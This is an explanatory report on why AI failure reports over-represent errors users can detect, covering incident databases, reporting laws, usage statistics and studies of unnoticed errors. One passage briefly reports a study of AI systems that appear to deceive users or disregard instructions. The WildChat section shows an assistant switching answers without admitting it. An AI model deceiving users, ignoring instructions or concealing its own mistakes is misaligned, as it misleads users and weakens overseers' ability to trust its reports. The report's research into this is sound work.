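# Why AI failure reports over-represent errors their users were competent to detect

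## How an AI error becomes a counted failure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write code, translate, and give advice on health, law and money. Some of what they produce is wrong or harmful. Developers, researchers, journalists and regulators want to know how often this happens and in which subjects, and much of their evidence comes from failure reports. A failure report here means any record of an error. For example, a user clicks the thumbs-down under an answer or writes to the company to complain. A judge finds that a lawyer's brief cites a case that does not exist. A volunteer files a news story in a public database of AI incidents. A developer notifies a regulator that its system contributed to someone's injury.

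An error, by contrast, is any answer or piece of work from an AI system that is wrong or harmful, whether or not anyone notices. Failure reports cover only some of the errors, and there is a simple argument that the selection leans in a particular direction:

1. People often ask an AI assistant about things they do not know.
2. Someone who does not know a subject is badly placed to notice a wrong answer in it.
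3. An error that nobody notices produces no failure report.
4. So failure reports over-represent the errors of competent users, and errors in subjects where answers are easy to check.

Failure reports over-represent errors that users were competent to detect, meaning that these errors make up a larger share of the reports than of all errors. This is a form of detection bias, the distortion in failure counts that occurs because people are more likely to notice some errors than others.

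Unnoticed errors go unreported almost by definition, provided "unnoticed" means that nobody noticed them, including people other than the user. An opposing lawyer may look up a citation that the lawyer who filed it never read, and a journal's readers may do the same for a scientific paper, so errors that the user had no chance of catching can still come to light. Whether people really do ask about what they do not know is an empirical question, and the next section covers the evidence. Users can also notice some errors without knowing the subject. A beginner who asks for a program finds out that it is broken when it crashes, even without understanding any of the code. A checkable error is one that the person reading the answer could confirm with the knowledge and tools at hand, and sometimes the tools are enough. Finally, the conclusion assumes that other things are equal, including how often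 the assistant makes mistakes for experts and for other users. If experts set it harder tasks, it may go wrong more often for them, and a large number of complaints from experts would then partly reflect a large number of errors.

The word "competent" also conflates being able to check an answer, checking it, and reporting an error. Only the first is competence in the ordinary sense. A pharmacist who asks an assistant about a dose can check the answer, but on a busy afternoon she may not. If she does check it and finds it wrong, she may use the right figure and tell no one. The argument works if competent people are more likely to complete all three steps, which is a stronger claim than that they know more.

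### The arithmetic of a misleading count

Four quantities determine how many reports to expect from a group of users:

expected failure reports = exposure × error rate × detection probability × reporting probability

Exposure is the number of answers or uses in which an error could have occurred. The error rate is the share of those that are wrong or harmful. Detection probability is the chance that someone notices a given error, which depends on both whether they can check and whether they do. Reporting probability is the chance that a noticed error leads to a recorded report. The formula assumes that nobody reports a correct answer as wrong or counts the same error twice. Real collections of reports break both assumptions, but the formula is good enough to show what can go wrong.

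Here is an example with invented numbers. One group of users consists of programmers, the other of people asking about their health.

| | Programmers | Health askers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (answers) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 5% |
| Errors | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Detection probability | 60% | 6% |
| Errors noticed | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 5% |
| Failure reports | 600 | 150 |

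The assistant is two and a half times as likely to mislead someone asking about health as it is to mislead a programmer, yet programmers file four times as many reports. Programming errors make up 29% of all errors but 80% of the reports. A developer who assigned engineers according to the complaints would put most of them on programming, even though most of the errors are in health answers.

The general condition for such a reversal is easy to state. Write e for the error rate, d for the detection probability and r for the reporting probability, and take two groups with equal exposure, of which group 2 has the higher error rate. Group 2 will nevertheless produce fewer reports whenever

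(d₁ × r₁) / (d₂ × r₂) > e₂ / e₁

The ranking flips when the gap between the groups in noticing and reporting errors is wider than the gap in their error rates. In the example, noticing and reporting differ tenfold and error rates differ by a factor of two and a half, so the ranking flips. If the health askers noticed 30% of their errors instead of 6%, they would file 750 reports to the programmers' 600. The ranking would then be right, but the reports would still make the two groups look much closer than they are. A raw count also over-represents whichever group uses the assistant more. Dividing the reports by exposure corrects for that, but not for differences in noticing and reporting.

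An opposite bias in reporting can cancel the bias in detection. Suppose the programmers fix most of the bugs they find without telling anyone, and report only 0.5% of them. They now file 60 reports against the health askers' 150, which matches the true ratio of the error rates even though the detection bias is as large as before. Applying the argument to a real count therefore requires some knowledge of how often users report the errors they notice, as well as how often they notice them.

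A more basic difficulty is that very different error rates can produce the same number of reports. We would expect 150 reports from health askers if the assistant errs 5% of the time and its users catch 6% of the errors, but also if it errs 0.5% of the time and they catch 60%. The two later sections on correcting counts discuss whether extra information can distinguish these cases.

### Six filters between a harm and a database entry

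Two public collections are good examples because outsiders can see how they gather their entries. The AI Incident Database is a volunteer-supported catalogue of harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and counts incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when it was written, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

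These numbers are tiny for products with so many users. Mengesha and colleagues explain why with a funnel of six filters, all of which an incident must pass to get into a database. In an invented example, a tenant asks a chatbot how many days she has to contest an eviction notice, gets the wrong answer, misses the deadline and loses her flat.

To pass the detection filter, the harm must be visible to somebody, so she has to learn that the true deadline was earlier. Attribution requires somebody to recognise the harm as an AI failure, and she may well blame herself or the court instead. Recording requires a record that survives, which here depends on whether she kept the conversation. Disclosure requires the record to reach somebody who reports it, perhaps a legal-aid lawyer who knows a journalist. Capture requires the database to pick up the published report, and scope requires the event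 to fit the database's definition of an incident.

The formula's detection probability combines detection and attribution, because the tenant has not noticed an AI error until she knows both that something went wrong and that the chatbot caused it. The other four filters make up the reporting probability. The effects of all six multiply, so if each let through half of the harms that reached it, one harm in 64 would end up in the database.

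Because the probabilities of noticing, recording and reporting an error multiply, a skewed count does not by itself prove detection bias. The invented example attributed the tenfold gap between programmers and health askers entirely to differences in noticing errors. The gap would also be tenfold if both groups noticed errors equally well, but a health asker's error was a third as likely as a programmer's to leave a surviving record, and that record was three-tenths as likely to reach someone who reports it. Someone looking only at the finished database would see the same totals in both cases and could easily attribute them to the wrong cause.

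### Who fills the databases

The later filters are clearly at work in both collections. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, mostly news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, it had received 5,866, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most of the contributors they asked send in articles they happen to read about incidents, though some use keyword alerts, or translation software to cover sources in other languages. Contributions are very uneven. The database's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents, well over half of each total. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied an earlier copy with 962 incidents and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. *Designing Incident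 Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) adds that most of the top contributors come from civil society rather than the companies that build or run the systems.

So the typical entry comes from an attentive news reader, usually after a journalist has reported the error, rather than from the user who received the bad answer. Whether that weakens the argument about competent users depends on where the journalist got the story. If a user had to notice the error before there was any story, the user's competence still matters, and the later filters add to its effect. If a bystander, a court or a police investigation revealed the error, the user's competence may hardly matter.

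The OECD monitor uses software rather than volunteers to choose stories. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service named Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". Language models then sort the events that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD expects the monitor to capture only a subset of all incidents, and it is still developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. Until that is available, the monitor cannot include an error that no news outlet covers.

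Databases that rely on news also rely on English. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, a note on the method in use before November 2024, reports that Event Registry takes in over 150,000 English articles every day. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English, and under-represent harm that is slow, diffuse or spread across a whole system. Their scale runs from an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a company statement to a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language. The credit model marks down residents of certain postcodes for years until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever identifies the pattern. The people it harms probably cannot see the error, but they also lack money for a lawsuit, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender has every reason to keep quiet.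 It is hard to say how much of the under-reporting is due to the error being difficult to detect.

News editors' interests also shift over time. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage relative to others. A theme can therefore shrink in the count even if the underlying errors don't change.

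Unlike complaints and ratings, incident databases collect harms and near harms. A programmer who spots a bug in generated code before running it has prevented the harm, so there is no incident to record. Competence therefore raises the number of thumbs-down clicks but may well lower the number of incidents, which counts against the argument. These databases hold many events that people can recognise without special knowledge. Richards and colleagues give Tesla crashes and deepfake scams as typical of the AI Incident Database. Its contents are not direct evidence that expert users dominate failure reports, but they are better evidence for the wider point that the reports over-represent visible errors.

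One entry can also stand for many errors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who run the database, points out that when a product has millions of users, even a small chance of a made-up answer can affect thousands of people in much the same way. Such harm may be impossible to observe in any individual case. The editors have proposed filing these repetitions as variants of a known incident, which is sensible for a catalogue but makes the number of incidents a poor guide to the number of errors.

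The OECD monitor, by contrast, counts some events more than once. It gathers articles on an event for four days and is likely to record later articles about it as a new event.

### A count that rose while the rate fell

Mengesha and colleagues work through one case in which all these quantities differ. They set out to count the conversations in which an American user sought support about suicide or self-harm and an AI system encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and eight and 77 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, the monitor's figures fell to one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

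The researchers then estimated the real totals from other sources. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published the share of its weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (around 0.15%) and how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations like these. The researchers scaled these figures up to all chatbots and all American users. They estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million went wrong, and about 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million went wrong. Failures increased, but conversations increased faster, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to about a third. The raw entries in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold, which would have wrongly suggested that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous per conversation.

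The estimates are rough. They assume every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and the stated confidence is medium, with about 59% given to the conclusion that the rate fell while exposure rose. But even if they were off by a factor of ten, the likely number of bad conversations would still far exceed the handful of recorded cases. Users' lack of expertise is probably not the main reason for that gap. Mengesha and colleagues describe harm of this kind as too diffuse, private or personal for individual reporting to capture, which suggests that many cases go uncounted because users don't disclose them. Some of those users will also have failed to recognise a bad response as bad, so missed detection must explain part of the gap, but the data don't show how much is due to each.

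Researchers who collect AI failures from social media rather than from the news expect their samples to favour users with technical knowledge. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the platform X for posts in which AI systems appeared to deceive their users or disregard instructions, and identified 698 separate incidents over five months. They warn that less technical users may not recognise such behaviour as noteworthy, so the collection probably favours people with enough technical literacy to understand it. They also warn that confidentiality often prevents professional developers from posting transcripts, which would exclude some of the most competent observers. Both expectations are reasonable, but the study did not measure either effect.

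### What the law requires

A legal duty to report AI failures could in principle replace reliance on volunteers and news desks, but existing duties are narrow, and the largest has barely taken effect.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template while the duty was still due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law nicknamed the Digital Omnibus, changed the timetable. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product legislation.

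The duty to report under Article 73 seems to cover little until the definition of a high-risk system takes effect. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. It does not name Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule. Once the definition takes effect, some reports will go to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, instead of to national authorities. The Office oversees most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many of the best-known assistants wherever they count as high-risk.

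A separate EU duty has applied since August 2025. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that are serious in the ordinary sense. The case of the tenant with the wrong deadline would very likely not be reported under this duty.

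American reporting duties are narrower still. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to only a handful of frontier developers. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system, and do not require the reports to be published. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI. A year earlier, Wei and Heim had counted China, where an August 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to give users a channel for reporting problems and to report "illegal content" to the government. The disagreement is probably about definitions, since illegal content and wrong answers only partly overlap.

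All of these duties to report an incident depend on somebody noticing it. According to a summary by the certification firm AI CERTs, European rules give a provider two days to report the most serious incidents, such as those affecting critical infrastructure, after becoming aware of them. The deadline therefore never starts for an incident the provider doesn't know about. A chatbot's provider often learns of a bad answer only if the user complains, and users can complain only about errors they are able to notice.

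A reporting duty changes only the last factor in the formula. Suppose that in the invented example, a law ensured that every noticed error was reported. Programmers would then account for 12,000 reports and health askers for 3,000. There would be twenty times as many reports as before, but the ranking would be just as wrong, and 47,000 of the health askers' 50,000 errors would still go unreported.

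Article 72 of the AI Act is more promising here. It requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and to collect and analyse data on how they perform. A provider that looked for errors this way would not have to wait for a complaint. But the Act does not specify how to do the analysis, as Mengesha and colleagues observe. Under the July 2026 amendment, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

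## What people ask assistants, and whether they can check the answers

The argument's first step is that people often ask AI assistants about things they do not know. The companies that run the assistants have the best evidence on this because they hold the conversations. But those records don't show what users already knew, so researchers always have to infer from the kind of request whether a user could have judged the answer.

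### What people ask ChatGPT

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort more than a million messages into 24 topics. Adults on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent the messages between May 2024 and mid-2025. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, did not read the messages, but they checked the model's sorting against human judgements on a separate, public set of conversations.

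Three broad groups make up nearly 80% of messages: practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%). The table below lists some of the larger topics, plus programming. The shares come from Chatterji and colleagues, but the last column is this report's own judgement.

| Request | Share of messages | Can the asker judge the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or critique text the user supplied | 10.6% | Usually, since the user knows what the text should say |
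| Computer programming | 4.2% | Partly, by running the code |
| Specific facts | 18.3% | Yes, but only by looking them up elsewhere |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | Sometimes, by trying it |
| Tutoring and teaching | 10.2% | Often not, since the user is there to learn |
| Health, fitness, beauty and self-care | 5.7% | Often not, and results are slow and ambiguous |
| Translation | 4.5% | Often not, if the user reads only one of the languages |

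In this grouping, users can readily judge the result in about 15% of messages (their own text and code) and are poorly able to judge it in about 20% (teaching, health and translation). Another 27% are requests for facts and how-to advice, which users could check but only by taking an extra step. The other 38% is everything else, such as drafting emails, making images and chatting. These totals are rough, because moving a single topic to another group would change them a lot.

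The topic categories are also broad. David Deming, an economist and co-author, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most "writing" requests are for things like summarising documents, cutting 1,000 words down to 800, or translating a text into Farsi. Someone who wrote the 1,000 words can judge the shortened version, but she can check a summary only by reading the full document, and a Farsi translation only if she reads Farsi. A later study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), notes that "practical guidance" does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. A cardiologist and her patient can also send the same question about a heart drug, and both count as the same topic even though only the cardiologist is likely to spot a wrong dose.

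During the study period, use moved away from the requests that are easiest to judge. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. In the last year of their data, writing fell from 34% to 24% of messages and technical help from nearly 12% to 5%. Some of the fall in technical help may only mean that programmers switched to specialised tools. OpenAI publishes regular updates, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) cautions that the figures leave out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding product, and so probably under-represent technical use.

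OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people at work are more than twice as likely as people outside work to have ChatGPT produce something rather than answer a question. Outside work, asking for information or clarification is still the largest category. The fastest-growing use, images and other media, makes up 7.8% of messages, and users can judge most pictures by looking at them.

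### What people ask Claude

Claude's users do much more programming. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, analysed a million conversations from one week in November 2025 and found that about a third involved computing or mathematical tasks, mostly coding. Education came second, at 15%.

Anthropic also had Claude estimate, for each conversation, whether the user could have done the task without help. This is the closest the published usage records come to measuring users' competence, and the result counts against the first premise. Claude judged that the user could have done the task in 88% of conversations overall, 96% of those about managing personal life, and 82% of those about software.

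There are two reasons to treat that figure with caution. First, someone who could work out her own visa deadline from the official guidance in an afternoon might not notice that Claude has given her the wrong one. Second, the estimates are based only on conversation text, and Anthropic treats them as accurate in direction rather than exact. To validate them, a researcher read a small set of transcripts from users who had given feedback on Claude, the only ones the company had permission to read. Users who give feedback may well be the ones who feel able to judge an answer, so detection bias could have affected the validation too.

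If the estimates are right, people asking about software are *less* likely to be able to do the task themselves than people asking for help with daily life. But they can often tell something is wrong when the code fails, whereas someone given a bad plan for a difficult conversation with a landlord may not find out that it was bad. Noticing an error may therefore depend less on expertise than on getting feedback from using the answer.

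Anthropic's report of June 2026 sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. In personal conversations, 25% produced an explanation and 22% a recommendation. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when users shifted from business correspondence and slide decks to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. These figures exclude Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so they too understate technical use.

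### How often people check

Even users who could check an answer may not do so. The largest survey on this is by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 66% of people using AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. The Australian version, where the first figure was 57%, lists the item as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". Someone who skipped a check only once could truthfully report that, so the item does not measure the share of answers that go unchecked. The 56% figure is probably too low,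 because people can report only the mistakes they found out about.

KPMG reports that 55% of people in the same survey believe they can evaluate the accuracy of AI responses, though nobody tested whether they can. Although 48% report little knowledge of AI, the two findings are compatible, since a nurse can catch a wrong dose without knowing how a language model works.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about its output, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. This suggests that competent users are more likely to check the output, as well as more able to. However, the evidence is a correlation between self-reports, and it concerns users' confidence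 in their ability, which may exceed their competence.

### Leaning on advice when the question is hard

In *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (Gino and Moore, 2007), people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. They relied too much on advice when the photographs were blurry and too little when they were clear. *Humans Rely More on Algorithms than Social Influence as a Task Becomes More Difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found something similar when people estimated the size of crowds in pictures. As the counting got harder, participants relied more on advice they believed came from an algorithm than on advice from other people.

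Relying on advice is usually sensible when you know little about a subject. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. But when the advice is wrong, the people most inclined to accept it are also the least able to tell, so failure counts can miss these errors.

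Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave people reasoning and knowledge questions with the option of using ChatGPT. According to Futurism, over half of the participants used it, and they tended to accept its answers even when they were wrong. Birchtree, a personal blog, quotes Valerio Capraro of the University of Milano-Bicocca on an experiment in which people's accuracy fell from 27% to 9% while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. People who have become more confident in a wrong answer have little reason to report it. The experiment doesn't measure how often assistants are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose a model and questions that would produce wrong answers.

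Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) recognised fewer errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

In a 2002 speech, the novelist Michael Crichton described reading a newspaper article on a subject you know well and finding it full of mistakes, then turning the page, forgetting the mistakes, and trusting the next article. He called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. Bloggers have since applied the idea to AI, including Nielsen in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*.

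Whether Crichton was right affects failure counts. A lawyer who catches ChatGPT misdescribing a statute might then check its medical advice more carefully, in which case her legal expertise helps her detect medical errors and detection bias shrinks. If she forgets the mistake, she will keep reporting only legal errors.

A direct test would show people errors in their own subject and then measure how much they trust the same assistant on another. The closest studies don't do this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. The 49% may have reacted as Crichton described, or they may never have trusted the assistant much to begin with. One participant described the opposite of Crichton's amnesia, saying he would never trust ChatGPT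 on important questions in areas where he had no knowledge.

An experiment described by Paderborn University also suggests that people don't simply forget an AI system's mistakes. Participants noticed when the system's advice got worse and trusted it less, and their trust did not fully return when the advice improved. But they did only one kind of task, so the experiment could not show whether distrust carries over from one subject to another.

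The evidence is better for the first half of Crichton's observation, that people spot errors mainly in subjects they know. Most people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar topics. One looked for odd wording instead, which will work less well as the models' prose improves.

### The case that people delegate what is cheap to check

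Researchers chose the questions in most of these experiments, but in ordinary life people choose what to ask an assistant, and a sensible person will hand over work that is slow to do and quick to check. You might ask an assistant to shorten your own letter, or to find a word you can't quite remember, because you will recognise a good answer. If most use were like this, most errors would be checkable, and reports consisting mostly of checkable errors would hardly be distorted.

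Programming is the main example of work where users can check the answers. A function that takes an hour to write can be run in seconds. Programmers also have automated tests, and version control lets them undo a change that goes wrong. They use assistants far out of proportion to their numbers. Computing and mathematical occupations account for about 4% of US employment, according to Anthropic, but about a third of Claude conversations in the November 2025 sample. The most common task in that sample was fixing software errors.

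There is also some evidence that users catch errors as they go. Anthropic compared Claude's success rate in chats with its success rate on requests from other companies' software, for which it analyzed only a single request and response. Success on the single requests fell to 50% for tasks that would take a human about 3.5 hours. In chats it fell much more slowly, and by extrapolation would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that this is because users can correct Claude during a chat. The two sets of tasks differ, and users may not bring Claude long tasks they expect to fail. If Anthropic is right, though, chat users notice and fix many errors that never become failure reports, so the reports would under-represent competent users.

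Ease of checking cannot fully explain why programmers use assistants so heavily, though. Programmers were also early adopters, and language models are good at code. On ChatGPT, which has a much broader range of users, more than twice as many messages ask for tutoring as for programming. People who ask to be taught a subject don't choose it because they can easily spot mistakes in the answers.

### Code that runs and code that is safe

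Tools that make programming answers easy to check help only the people who use them. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 questions from a programmers' help site to ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They then had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The programmers overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They usually caught errors that were obvious on the page, but often missed those they would have needed to run the code or read documentation to find.

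Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

The models in both studies are long obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the reason the programmers missed the flaws still applies. Ordinary use of a program exposes a crash, while a security flaw usually does nothing until somebody attacks it. Suppose an assistant writes a login page that puts whatever the visitor types straight into a database command. The page works for every ordinary name and passes every test that uses ordinary names, but an attacker who types a fragment of database code instead may be able to read everybody's records. The programmer sees the same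 thing on her screen whether or not the flaw is there, so she can't find it by running the code unless she already knows what to try.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested AI coding agents on 200 tasks from real open-source projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one agent produced working solutions 61% of the time, but only 10.5% of its solutions both worked and were secure. About five in six working solutions therefore had a security flaw, and a user who only ran the code would have accepted those too. The rate of flaws is probably lower in everyday programming, because the researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had previously introduced vulnerabilities.

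Newer models write better code, and automated scanners or a second AI model can now find many flaws that the user would miss, but somebody still has to run them. In a developer survey that Sonar published in January 2026, 96% of respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in the result.

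Users also have fewer chances to notice errors when they work with agents. Anthropic found that people writing a blog post in chat typically went through 13 rounds with Claude, while the typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

Companies can count the faults that turn up later, but these counts also miss faults that nobody notices. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share later reverted (undone) did not rise. This is reassuring about faults that break things quickly, but developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. If the share of faulty changes had risen from 4% to 8% while hurried reviewers went from catching half of the faults to catching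 a quarter, the share reverted would have stayed at 2%. Nothing suggests that this happened at the firm, but the revert rate cannot rule it out.

### How much of the premise survives

The argument should rest on the premise that people often ask for things whose errors they will not notice in ordinary use. This is safer than saying that people often ask about things they do not know, which is true of a good deal of use but probably not most. Many users could do the task themselves, given time. Whether they will notice that an answer is wrong depends on what they use it for as well as on how much they know. A novice will notice when a program crashes, while an experienced programmer may release code with a security flaw without noticing it.

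In this form, the claim applies to a large share of requests about teaching, health and translation, and to some about programming. It holds even if people tend to delegate tasks whose results are easy to check. It also predicts that, within a subject, errors that are easier to detect will be over-represented. Among programmers' complaints, for example, crashes should be over-represented relative to security flaws, even if every complaint comes from an expert.

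On the available estimates, experts' harder tasks do not seem to affect the pattern of reported errors much. In Anthropic's November 2025 data, Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks requiring less than a high-school education and 66% of those at college level. That is 13% more failures per task, a small difference compared with the effect of experts being even twice as likely to notice an error. In Anthropic's March 2026 report, people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and still succeeded more often. But long experience with Claude does not imply knowledge of the subject, and the November success rates are based on Claude's own judgement, which may miss the same plausible errors that users miss.

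## Which failures users complain about in ChatGPT conversations

Some users complain to the assistant itself when it gives a bad answer. They tell it that it is wrong, paste in an error message, or repeat their request in capital letters. These complaints may never reach the company's support desk, but they stay in the conversation log, so anyone with the log can compare the failures that drew a complaint with those that didn't. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) makes this comparison for users of different skill levels, building on the same researchers' March 2026 study of 100,000 conversations.

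Both studies use WildChat, a public collection of anonymized conversations that people agreed to let researchers publish in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. People who know that strangers may read their messages probably hold back some private questions about health and money. Users often struggle to judge answers on these subjects, so WildChat may understate the problem.

### How AI models labelled 100,000 conversations

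The researchers call a failure visible if the user gave an overt sign that something was wrong, invisible if the user gave none, and mixed if a conversation contained both. They count more than wrong or harmful answers as failures. In one of their examples, someone asked for 75 words of directions for a teacher running the first meeting of a staff group. The assistant exceeded the word limit and gave generic advice without asking which grade or subject the group taught. The user could see both faults without special knowledge.

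AI models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately tagged each conversation with signs of how well it had gone, such as a factual mistake, a contradiction, or a user repeating a request. Then Claude Opus 4.6 used the tags to decide whether each conversation contained a failure and, if so, whether it was visible. The models had developed the tagging rules over several rounds, with guidance from the researchers.

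The checks on the labels also relied on AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 1,038 conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had marked as failures in an earlier set of labels. It confirmed 93% and rated another 2% plausible. This check could catch false alarms but not failures that Sonnet had missed. GPT-5.2 also relabelled a random sample of 2,000 conversations. It attached fewer tags and left many more failures unexplained, though the researchers considered the overall results much the same.

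By the final labels, 63% of the 100,000 conversations contained a failure. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. In about 13% of all conversations, then, there was a failure and the user gave an overt sign of trouble.

Some of that silence comes from how the study measures visibility. A user can react to an answer only by sending another message, so a failure in a conversation with a single exchange almost has to count as invisible. In the earlier set of labels, 78% of all failures were invisible, compared with 55% of failures in conversations with more than one exchange. The 55% is a fairer estimate of how often users who continue a conversation don't react to a failure.

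### Confident wrong answers and other silent failures

The researchers sorted invisible failures into eight types. In a "confidence trap", the type most relevant to the argument about competence, the assistant states something false without any sign of doubt and the user accepts it. Confidence traps were more common than visible failures. The most common type was "drift", in which the assistant wanders away from the request or adds things nobody asked for. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant competently answers a different question from the one the user meant. In a "walkaway", the user stops writing with the problem unsolved. The other four types are repetitive loops, unacknowledged contradictions, incomplete recoveries, and failures that fit nowhere else.

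Lack of knowledge is a natural explanation for confidence traps, because someone who doesn't know the subject has little reason to object. It explains drift and mismatches less well, since users know what they asked for. They may have decided that the answer was good enough, or that arguing wasn't worth the effort. The 79% is therefore the share of failures that users gave no sign of, which is larger than the share they couldn't detect.

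Even a confidence trap, in which the user by definition accepts a wrong answer, can be ambiguous. In an example from the March study, a user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT named Baltimore. The user asked for Baltimore's number and then Chicago's, and ChatGPT gave 348 and 492 homicides. When the user asked which city had the most homicides, ChatGPT answered Chicago, without admitting that it had changed its answer. The conversation is labelled a confidence trap, but the user asked about Chicago straight after hearing Baltimore's number and may well have been suspicious. The user seems to have caught the error, or at least worked around it, without complaining.

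Users complained disproportionately about failures that seemed to come from a lack of ability. In the review of 1,038 failed conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the assistant had lacked the knowledge or skill for the task, or had been able to do it but handled the conversation badly, for example by guessing what the user wanted instead of asking. It attributed 20% of visible failures mainly to lack of ability, compared with 7% of the whole sample. Guessing instead of asking occurred in 79% of the failed conversations. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore overestimate how often the assistant fails for lack of ability and underestimate how often it guesses.

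### Why programmers' failures are more visible

Among the ten most common subjects in the March study, only software development was strongly associated with visible failure. The researchers scored each association by dividing how often a subject and a type of failure occurred together by how often they would do so by chance. Suppose 10% of failures concern software and 8% are visible. If the two were unrelated, 0.8% of failures would be both. If 1.6% were both, the score would be 2. Because the calculation uses only failures, a higher failure rate among programmers would not in itself raise the score.

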